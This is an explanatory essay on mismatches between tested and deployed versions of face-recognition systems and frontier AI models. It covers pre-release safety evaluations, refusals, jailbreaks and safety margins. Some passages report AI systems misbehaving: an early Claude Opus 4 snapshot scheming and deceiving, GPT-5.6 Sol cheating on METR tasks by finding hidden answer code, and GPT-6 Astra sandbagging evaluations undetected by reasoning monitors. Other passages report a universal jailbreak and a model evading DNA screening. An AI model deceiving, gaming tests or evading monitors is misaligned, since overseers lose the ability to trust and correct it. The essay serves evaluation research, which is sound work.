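OpenAI caused the confusion by giving two different models the same name, but the December tests were not misleading. ARC Prize reported the number of samples, the cost and the training on its puzzles, and OpenAI had not yet released a version that the score could misrepresent. The mismatch began in April, and OpenAI acknowledged it that month. A buyer who kept quoting 88% for the released product after that made its own mistake. ARC Prize has since called the December model "o3-preview". If OpenAI had used that name from the start, it would have prevented much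 of the confusion.

### An older release: NEC's software at the US border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses software from NEC, a Japanese company, to compare travellers' faces with their passport and visa photographs. NIST's December 2019 study examined how face recognition algorithms performed on different groups of people. In one-to-one tests, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, but in searches of a large collection of photographs, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable differences between groups.

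John Wagner, a senior CBP official, cited this result in the agency's defence at a congressional hearing on 6 February 2020. He said CBP was using an algorithm "from one of the highest-performing vendors" in the study, and he was therefore confident that NIST's findings supported CBP's own results. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020), shows how questioning undermined this argument. NIST had tested specific algorithms, not vendors, and a company that makes an excellent algorithm may have sold its customer an earlier one.

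Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the committee, asked whether NIST had tested NEC-3, which he described as the algorithm the government was using. Charles Romine, who directed the NIST laboratory that ran the tests, replied that NIST had tested algorithms from NEC but had "no independent way" to verify that they were the ones CBP used, so CBP and NEC would have to attest to that. Wagner then said CBP was running an earlier NEC version. CBP was still trying out NEC-3, the version NIST had tested, and planned to switch to it in March.

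Romine would have had to say the same about any developer, since NIST sees only the software it receives and not what customers run.

The transcript does not show how much worse the earlier version was, if at all. Romine's written testimony describes "massive gains" in accuracy between 2013 and 2018, when developers replaced older techniques with neural networks, but a single upgrade may bring much less. CBP reported a match rate of 97 to 98% for the system in use, but a match rate reveals little about false matches, which were the main concern in NIST's study. Wagner said he was not aware of any false matches, though there might be a small handful.

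Even if NIST had tested the right version, its score would have described only part of CBP's system. Yvette Clarke, another member of the committee, cited a trial at airports in which the system captured a usable photograph of only 80% of passengers, although CBP had expected 97%. Most failures occurred because airline staff went back to checking documents by hand to speed up boarding. If the software matched 97 or 98% of the photographs it received, the system recognised about 78 of every 100 passengers. CBP's matching task was easier than NIST's, however, because CBP compares each traveller with at most a few thousand photographs, while NIST searched collections of up to 12 million.

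The March upgrade would not obviously fix a second mismatch. CBP used NEC's search software at airports and seaports, but its one-to-one software at land crossings. NIST had not yet tested the one-to-one software, according to Nextgov's *CBP Is Upgrading to a New Facial Recognition Algorithm in March*. NIST had found larger differences between groups in this type of software than in search software. The reassuring result for searches therefore did not cover travellers crossing the Mexican border on foot.

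Rogers's prepared statement claimed that NIST had found no statistically detectable race or gender bias in the algorithm the department was "adopting". That may have been accurate for the search software the department would use later, but it gave no assurance about the version CBP was using to check people that week.

CBP, the buyer, made this error. Nothing in the hearing suggests that NEC misled anyone by submitting its newest software to NIST, and CBP knew which version it was running. CBP had also sensibly signed an agreement for NIST to test its system with CBP's own data, and Nextgov reports that these tests would include the version NIST had not yet evaluated.

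### Evidence borrowed from another product: Essex Police

Essex Police began regularly using live facial recognition in August 2024. Cameras on a van film people in the street, and software from Corsight, an Israeli company, compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the pictures before anyone approaches the person.

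British public bodies must consider whether their practices could discriminate, so Essex Police had written an equality impact assessment of its facial recognition system. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, obtained the assessment under freedom of information law. In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* showed that much of the assessment's evidence concerned other software or other tasks. The force had confirmed that, as of 16 January 2025, it had not carried out or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing of the system.

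The assessment promised a threshold of 0.6 or above, on the grounds that false alerts were equally common in all demographic groups at those settings. This figure came from tests that the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, had carried out on NEC's NeoFace software, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use.

A threshold cannot be carried over from one product to another in this way, because each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores. A score of 0.6 from NEC's software may represent a closer or weaker resemblance than a 0.6 from Corsight's. The effect of moving the threshold also differs between products. On Corsight's scale of 1 to 100, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the rate of false alerts, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live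 Facial Recognition* (2026).

The force did not use the figure it had borrowed. Stephen Jennings, the officer who authorises the deployments, states in a later version of the *Equality impact assessment* (2026) that the threshold was 55 every time. By the halving rule, a threshold of 55 produces about 2.7 times as many false alerts as 60, a comparison the assessment does not make. The National Physical Laboratory later found no statistically significant differences between groups at either setting. The choice of 55 therefore turned out to be defensible, although the NEC tests had given the force no reason to think it was.

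The assessment also repeated the supplier's claim that NIST had measured a "bias differential" of 0.0006 for Corsight's software, the lowest of any it had tested. Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support the figure or the ranking. Jennings shows that the figure was calculated from the false match rates of an algorithm called Corsight_003 for four groups, at a threshold that gives white men a rate of 1 in 1,000.

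| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.0010 |
| Black men | 0.0007 |
| White women | 0.0005 |
| Black women | 0.0011 |

The differential is the highest rate minus the lowest, 0.0011 − 0.0005 = 0.0006. It looks tiny because all the rates are tiny, but Black women had 2.2 times as many false matches as white women. The differential also shrinks whenever the threshold goes up. If a stricter threshold cut all four rates to a tenth, the differential would fall to 0.00006, but Black women would still have 2.2 times as many false matches.

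NIST publishes its own ratio, which compares the highest and lowest rates across many combinations of age, sex and region. Computer Weekly reports a ratio of 113 for Corsight's algorithm and 5 for the best one, from the company Idemia. At least 21 algorithms did better than Corsight's. The supplier's calculation uses four groups, which hides most of this variation.

The NIST figures also came from one-to-one comparisons, whereas a police van searches a watchlist. Patrick Grother of NIST told Computer Weekly that if a developer builds a search out of separate one-to-one comparisons, the chance of a false match should grow in proportion to the length of the list. With a watchlist of 2,000, about the usual size in Essex, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce an average of two false matches for every person who walked past. The vans produced far fewer, so the force must have been using a much stricter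 setting than the one behind the NIST figures. Corsight last submitted an algorithm to NIST in mid-2022, two years before the first regular deployment.

Corsight called the article's facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which ones. The company and the force share responsibility for the bias claim, because Corsight supplied it and the force repeated it even though NIST's results were public. The NEC threshold was the force's own error. The force told Computer Weekly that its contract required its supplier to ensure sufficient testing, but that requirement does not make a test of NEC's software valid for Corsight's.

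### Two tests of Corsight's software

By the time the article appeared, researchers had begun testing the product in use. In February 2025, a University of Cambridge team had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software at the same threshold and got 89%. The force and the supplier could therefore choose between two official-looking figures nearly 40 points apart.

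The two teams used very different methods.

| | University of Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Place and time | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Cameras | Essex Police vans, live | Saved video from other forces' deployments |
| Identified at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
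| Black people's identification rate minus white people's | About 10 points, statistically significant | 3 points, not significant |

For this test, the laboratory reused street video from 2022, when it had tested NEC's software. The 401 participants had walked past police cameras about ten times each, making 3,988 passes in total. They had instructions to walk normally without looking down at a phone, and the weather was bright on all five days. The watchlist combined about 180,000 real police custody pictures with photographs in the same style, taken on the same day as the video.

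It then ran Corsight's software on the recordings with a low threshold of 35 and saved the scores, which made it possible to calculate the results at any higher threshold later. Because NEC's software had processed the same video, the method also allows a fair comparison between the two products. But it doesn't test the buyer's own equipment. The cameras, their positions and the lighting were those of London and Cardiff, not Essex.

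The Cambridge researchers measured the whole system the force was using, including its cameras, vans and the conditions in a Chelmsford street. This makes their result harder to compare with results for other products, but a better guide to how many wanted people the force would have found.

Neither study can show which of these differences caused the gap. Conditions clearly matter, since the rate in the laboratory's results ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus with the same software and threshold. That 9-point difference occurred in good weather, so winter light and different cameras might account for a much larger one. The software may also have differed. The laboratory identifies the version it tested as Apollo 4, whereas Jennings's summary of the Cambridge study refers only to "the Corsight Algorithm".

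In November 2025, the Essex data ethics committee advised Essex Police to bring both teams together to explain their different results, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the following May, describes advice that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, gave on the two reports, but does not describe a joint explanation from the two teams.

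The studies' findings on bias are more alike than their headlines suggest. In both, the software was best at identifying Black men. The laboratory measured identification rates of 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men, a gap of about three standard errors when only those two groups are compared. But this was the largest of the 15 gaps between its six groups of ethnicity and gender, and picking the largest after seeing the results exaggerates its importance, as best-of-N selection does. When the laboratory tested all six groups together, the differences were within the range expected from chance. More Black participants also happened to attend on the day with the highest identification rate, which added to the gap.

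A result that is not statistically significant may still reflect a real difference. The laboratory's finding therefore does not contradict the Cambridge one, and the force had reason to take both seriously.

The evidence on false alerts is thinner. Six people in the Cambridge study set off a false alert, and four of them were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. According to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. If false alerts fell on participants at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Jennings nevertheless writes that the study found no disparity in incorrect identifications. The laboratory recorded seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, all from three people, which is too few to compare groups. At a threshold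 of 50, it recorded 21, and the differences between groups became significant, with Black women affected most.

### The pause and the untested update

Essex Police stopped using the system after a deployment on 26 August 2025 and has given more than one reason. Jennings describes three false alerts in the preceding nine days, and lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. The force told Computer Weekly (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*) that it had paused because of the potential bias, while it worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by Britain's data protection regulator.

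During the pause, Corsight adjusted the algorithm to narrow the gap between groups in correct identifications. It also changed settings so that the software now waits until a face in the live picture is 60 pixels in size, instead of 50, and rejects watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide. These settings should reduce false alerts from poor images, but the 60-pixel minimum may also make the system miss people who never come close enough to the camera. The force now had a newer model version than the one the two studies had tested.

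The dates support this reading, but not conclusively. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, while the force told Computer Weekly that month that the testing would take place over the summer. According to the ethics committee's minutes, the force went back to Corsight after both teams had returned their differing results, and Corsight had made its adjustments by November. The laboratory's report came out in March 2026, but it describes a test of Apollo 4 and does not mention an update.

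Essex Police told reporters that it had "sought further academic assessment" after working with the supplier. The force describes no test of the new version in the account it published in May 2026, although that phrase suggests one. It mentions Taylor's advice, which interpreted the two existing reports, and its own review of earlier deployments, which had used the older software. When the force resumed using the software, it relied on the supplier, which "confirmed" that it had reduced the disparity. It had also relied on the supplier's claims about NIST's tests when it first started.

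Taylor told the force that the laboratory's results did not support a threshold above 55 or, except in special circumstances, below 50. Lowering it from 55 to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought was not necessarily worth it. The force kept 55. If Corsight's adjustment changed how the software calculates similarity scores, a threshold of 55 may no longer give the results on which Taylor based his advice, and the force would again be using a threshold from tests of different software.

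Deployments resumed in April 2026. By late July, the vans had scanned 353,000 faces, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. These results provide almost no evidence about the update, because the old version would probably have had no false alerts either. Before the pause, the system produced four in about 2.6 million faces, which is equivalent to about half of one in 353,000.

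The live figures also cannot show whether the update fixed the problem Corsight meant to correct, which was the disparity the Cambridge study found in how often the system recognised people on the watchlist. To measure that in the street, the force would need to count the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, which it cannot do. Both teams therefore used participants whose movements they could record. The National Physical Laboratory still has its video, so it could run the updated software on the same 3,988 passes and compare the results with those for Apollo 4. Only another trial with the force's own vans could show whether the system now recognises more than half of the people on the watchlist who walk past.

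## Which version safety testers receive before release

Developers often keep training a model and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch, so the version that customers will use may not exist when pre-deployment testing begins. Evaluators who start early test a version that will change, but if they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days to test it.

A developer can give external evaluators an early checkpoint, a near-final one, a version with reduced safeguards, or several of these. An early checkpoint gives the evaluators time to prepare and the developer time to fix any problems they find. But it may lack a dangerous ability that the finished model has, or have faults that the developer later corrects. A near-final checkpoint is a better guide to the product but leaves less time for testing and fixes. A version with reduced safeguards lets evaluators measure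 what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not how well the safeguards work.

### Faulty checkpoints: o1 and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. According to the system card, the company had used a near-final checkpoint, not the released version, for its own dangerous-capability tests and for outside red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI described the later changes as small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

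Two government bodies, the UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), also tested o1 before its release. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes "a number of performance issues" in the version they received. The model made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, then compared it with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

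On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. It did worse than the best earlier model on a British set of beginner-level challenges (36% against 46%) and on software engineering tasks (50% against 67%). The institutes warned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

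A small improvement in formatting can have a large effect on such tests because an agent has to call tools many times. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and fails if any of them is badly formatted. If 3% of calls are badly formatted, the model gets through all 20 in 54% of attempts. If later training cuts the error rate to 0.5%, that rises to 90%, even though the model is no better at hacking or programming. The institutes' recovery mechanisms would have reduced this effect, but the institutes could not say by how much. The tested version may therefore have made o1 look less capable than the released product was.

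Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of the model for scheming, meaning deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. Apollo found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic explained in its system card that the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, and that it had not fully diagnosed this fault when it shared the snapshot but had largely fixed it before release. Many of Apollo's tests gave the model its goal in the system prompt, so the fault probably caused much of the deception Apollo found.

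Apollo's warning was sound for the snapshot it tested, but it was not a finding about the released model. The warning still matters even though Anthropic later fixed the fault, because finding such faults while there is time to correct them is a good reason to test early. Judging how well the fix worked requires results from a later version, and for Opus 4 those came mainly from Anthropic itself.

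### How refusals hide what a model can do

Chatbots usually have two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and also runs filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. OpenAI and some evaluators call a version with neither layer "railfree" or "helpful-only".

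Suppose a model can correctly answer 40 of a test's 50 routine questions and 20 of its 50 most sensitive ones, for a true score of 60%. The product version refuses all the sensitive questions, so it scores 40% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers. If the evaluator excludes refusals, it scores 80%, because the remaining questions are easier for the model. The evaluator can measure the true 60% only with a version that answers every question.

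SecureBio, a non-profit that tests how much models know about dangerous biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The filters were off, but the trained refusals were still in place. On a 322-question test of practical virology, the later checkpoint scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. It refused no questions, so refusals did not affect the score.

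Refusals mattered more when the model had to carry out tasks. In one task, an agent tries to design DNA fragments that get past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. The checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of attempts. On a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts. SecureBio also found that the model sometimes helped after refusing. In one task, every run contained a refusal, but the model often went on to suggest an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

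When OpenAI prepared GPT-5.6 Sol two months later, it gave SecureBio a launch candidate, which OpenAI described as representative of the release, and a railfree version of the same checkpoint. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused the DNA screening task outright, but the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested. It evaded one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with only the launch candidate could not have measured this ability.

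Anthropic considers versions with and without safeguards separately. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

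### What the US government receives

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly evaluate "national security-related capabilities and risks", according to NIST's May 2026 announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and some tests can take place in classified environments.

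The announcement does not name any model that CAISI tested in this way or describe how far a developer reduced the safeguards. The difference between "reduced" and "removed" could matter, because if a version still refuses a tenth of dangerous requests, those refusals may prevent CAISI from measuring some of the model's abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that CAISI received a "representative launch checkpoint" and versions with reduced refusals for its biological and cyber tests. In the cyber tests, CAISI's experts questioned the launch version first and, when it refused, switched to one with reduced refusals. This let them see both what an ordinary user would get and what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

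CAISI found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's dangerous biology capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. The helpful-only baseline was important because a version of GPT-5.5 with few refusals could have looked more capable than the public version of GPT-5 just because it refused less.

Britain's AISI also received a launch checkpoint and a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5. AISI says evaluators should also be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, since extra training may bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. It also wants the developer to share its own test results and its methods for getting the best performance from the model, because even a version without safeguards can look weak if the evaluator doesn't know how to use it.

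### Testing the safeguards themselves

SecureBio tests whether models refuse high-risk biological prompts and answer harmless ones. The later GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer high-risk prompts than the released GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's score included the effect of its filters, and SecureBio had tested the GPT-5.5 checkpoint with the filters off, so it could not draw a clear conclusion about how the released GPT-5.5 would behave.

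SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group on 26 June 2026. The model correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models on this test refuse over 90%. SecureBio had tested two versions before release, but it could not have obtained this result from either because OpenAI kept the filters off throughout that assessment.

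AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release on 23 April. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. According to the system card, AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked, because the version it received had "a configuration issue".

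In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objects that OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 without an outside check of the safeguards it would actually have, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word. He praises companies for allowing outside tests and does not claim that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI had some evidence that the changes worked. It had also run outside red-teaming campaigns, and it reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones. AISI's experts had needed only six hours to find a jailbreak in the earlier configuration. Experts would have needed a similar amount of time to attack the final configuration to show whether it was harder to break.

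### How long testers get

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 working days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods, according to miclchen's compilation of published testing times. Few of the tests in the compilation lasted that long. An AI model collected the times, and miclchen spot-checked them.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 was one of the longest, at three weeks. METR received access four weeks before the model's release on 7 August 2025. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, only a week before its release, and Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice". AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026.

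Three working days is much less than the one to two weeks that AISI allows for even its lightest tests. AISI could run automated tests in three days but would have little time left to investigate a surprising result. It prepares for short deadlines by designing its tests, planning the analysis and drafting the report before it receives the model.

Dates can also overstate how long an evaluator had with the right version. METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025:

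- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received a second checkpoint.
- On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected the main results after the bug notice, which left two days until the preliminary report and a week until the release. It had still made good use of the early checkpoint, identifying broken tasks by reviewing that version's failed attempts and including it in trials of two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Both checkpoints failed every attempt at these projects. If METR had waited until OpenAI named a final version, it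 would have had eight days for the whole evaluation.

The table summarises the main cases. Testing times are for access or for the evaluation itself, depending on what the developer or evaluator published.

| Model and tester | Version tested | Testing time | Release | Known fault, difference or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, US AISI and UK AISI | Pre-release version | "Limited period" | 5 December 2024 | Faulty tool use; another version might score higher |
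| Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research | Early snapshot | Not given | 22 May 2025 | Obeyed harmful system prompts; largely fixed later |
| GPT-5, METR | First checkpoint on 10 July | 3 weeks | 7 August 2025 | METR relied partly on assurances from OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI | Early snapshot | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 | Short notice |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | Early checkpoint, then the final one | 2 weeks | 19 November 2025 | Possible bug; METR repeated its tests |
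| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | Two checkpoints, filters off | 8 days | 23 April 2026 | "Differ slightly" from the released version |
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Launch checkpoint and reduced-refusal version | Not given | 23 April 2026 | AISI could not check the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Final checkpoint and railfree version | Not given | 26 June 2026 (limited) | Frequent cheating made the result unclear |

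### Are late changes small?

Developers can defend submitting earlier checkpoints on practical grounds. If testers had to wait for the final version, either the tests would be shorter or the launch would be later. Most of a model's knowledge comes from earlier training, so a few more days of adjustment may add little to what it can do. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions similar enough to the one the developer will deploy. But it calls the precise definition of "similar" an open scientific question.

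Critics reply that even a small change may alter the results that matter most, and that outsiders have to take the developer's word that the change was small. SecureBio's testing period for GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before the release. OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints SecureBio tested "differ slightly" from the deployed model, and that SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on that model and report any differences as needed.

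A later result suggests that the difference may not have been slight on one test, World Class Bio, which has 96 biology questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. The later GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2%, with a margin of 0.6 points. SecureBio reports in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that the new model scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. This implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, roughly six points higher than the checkpoint.

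Late training is only one possible cause of the six-point difference. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions, and if SecureBio counted those as wrong in April but left them out later, that alone would raise the score to about 56%. SecureBio may also have run GPT-5.5 with different software or settings the second time, though OpenAI's Codex software made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this test. The post does not specify which version of GPT-5.5 the comparison used, so the difference does not measure the effect of late training.

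A gap of that size could change how an evaluator describes a model. In April, SecureBio wrote that the checkpoint did not exceed the best earlier OpenAI models on this test. GPT-5.4 had scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, and GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2%. A score of 59% would put GPT-5.5 between them.

Small changes matter even more when an evaluator reports whether a model can complete a task at all. One of AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had completed it. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. An earlier checkpoint with a 5% chance would do so only 40% of the time, so an evaluator testing it would probably report that the model could not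 complete the attack.

The developer could use the same calculation to reply that even if AISI had tested exactly the right version, it would have seen no success 35% of the time, so chance alone could have changed the finding. METR's uncertainty is also large compared with the effect of most late changes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A slightly better checkpoint would probably have fallen well inside that range.

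METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but still got no clear result, because the model often cheated, for example by finding hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure robust. For this model, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate far more than any plausible difference between late checkpoints would have.

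The developers' case for submitting an earlier version is therefore stronger for some tests than for others. A checkpoint from two weeks before launch is probably a fair guide to a model's general knowledge if the developer changed only its late training. It is a poor guide to how often the model will refuse a request or format a tool call correctly, because developers may adjust these behaviors just before launch. It is an even worse guide to the filters, which a developer can change without touching the model. For those, an evaluator needs the final configuration, even if it has already tested the model's abilities on an earlier version.

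Developers can also leave a safety margin for later changes, which the next section covers. An evaluator could check whether the version it tested is a good proxy for the final one by repeating a small part of its tests on the final version and comparing the scores. It would need to repeat enough questions to detect a change that mattered, since ten questions would reveal only a very large difference.

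### What deliberate selection would look like

A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could submit a checkpoint it knew to be weak. Outsiders would then see that the tested version scored lower than the released one. But an honest developer that shared an early checkpoint would often produce the same pattern, because further training usually improves a model.

Internal records would be much better evidence. They might show that the developer had two checkpoints ready on the day it gave the evaluator access, knew their scores on similar tests, and sent the lower-scoring one for that reason. Early-access partners can also receive models before release, and OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 of them. If a company gave such partners a stronger checkpoint than its safety testers had at the same time, that would be another sign, because the company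 could not say the stronger one wasn't ready. It might still have another reason, such as a later start for one of the groups.

No such evidence is public for the cases in the table, and several details suggest that the developers were not choosing versions to get favorable results. OpenAI told METR about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked it to repeat the tests, which would be odd if the company wanted a result from a faulty version. It gave SecureBio and METR versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, which could only make the model look more dangerous. The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot produced a worse safety result than Anthropic would have wanted.

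The faults may also be honest mistakes, which developers make in their own tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company corrected the model's health scores 19 days after release because of a "misconfiguration". The configuration issue that kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's safeguards may have been a similar mistake. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without an independent result that could have been unfavourable.

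The lack of public evidence of deliberate selection is only weakly reassuring, because the companies hold the records that would reveal it. METR tries to reduce its dependence on trust by asking developers to answer a checklist. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR did not independently verify these statements. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that similar answers about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in the results.

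A developer's written answers about which version it submitted have some value even if no one verifies them. A company that quietly sends a weak checkpoint can later claim it was the best one available. A specific written statement makes it possible to catch the company in a lie if its records become public. An evaluator could also ask whether the developer had a more capable version of the same model on the day it gave access and, if so, why it did not send that version.

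A model might also score low because it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform covertly on evaluations, the model could do so without being detected by systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI has found this mainly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and reports that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an evaluator who sees only a low score would have trouble telling whether the developer sent a weak checkpoint, the checkpoint had a bug, or a capable model underperformed on purpose.

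Developers can also choose not to share a version with external testers before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but kept its successor, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing.

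## When a changed model needs a new safety test

AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. How much this matters depends on what Anthropic changed after Mythos 5 and whether results for Mythos 5 still apply to 5.1. Every developer that updates a model has to judge whether earlier results still apply, and for most updates the developer makes that judgment alone.

### Two ways to cover a changing model

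One approach is to test the exact version that will go on sale, so that nobody has to guess what later training will add. The developer has to freeze the weights, system prompt, thinking budget and filters while the evaluators work. The EU's code of practice describes 20 working days as an appropriate time for evaluators to have, so the freeze could last four weeks. The result covers only that version, so after the next update the developer has to decide again whether a new test is needed.

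The other approach is to test an earlier version and require a safety margin. If the earlier version is far enough below a dangerous level of ability, the finished model should be below that level too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does this by setting an alert threshold on early-warning tests, low enough that a model should reach it before becoming dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, specified the size of the margin. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) for errors.

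The argument for a safety margin has three premises. Let m be the tested version's score and D the score at which a model would be dangerous.

1. Later changes will raise the model's ability by at most g points.
2. The test understates the model's ability by at most e points.
3. The developer sets the alert threshold, A, no higher than D − g − e.

If m is below A, the finished model's ability is at most m + e + g, which is less than D. This argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises.

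The first premise is the hardest to support because the evidence for g comes from past updates, and the next update may use a new method. A developer can partly address this by promising to test again before it exceeds a set amount of extra training. But other people can improve a model too. Customers write better scaffolds, and if the weights are public, anyone can train the model further. The developer can't recall public weights if the margin turns out to be too small.

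The second premise fails if evaluators don't get the model's best performance, as may have happened with the o1 checkpoint that made mistakes when calling tools. Even the developer may need several attempts to establish what its model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. It concluded in September 2026 that Astra did reach that level, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. The first round of tests would not have been enough if OpenAI had needed a firm finding before it took precautions.

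The third premise is only arithmetic once g and e are known, but the drawback of a low threshold is that harmless models will cross it too. Under the EU code, companies should choose a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment (g) and for tests that understate ability (e), but the code doesn't specify the numbers.

### A margin that holds and one that fails

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The last ten updates each added between 3 and 12 percentage points, so the developer allows 15 points for later gains and another 8 for ability the test might miss. The alert threshold is therefore 50 − 15 − 8, or 27%.

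Two months before launch, a checkpoint completes 22% of the tasks and passes. With better tools it would have completed 27%, so the test underestimated it by 5 points. The remaining training adds another 9 points. The released model can therefore complete 36% of the tasks, which is still below the dangerous level of 50%, so the safety margin was large enough to cover both the underestimate and the later training.

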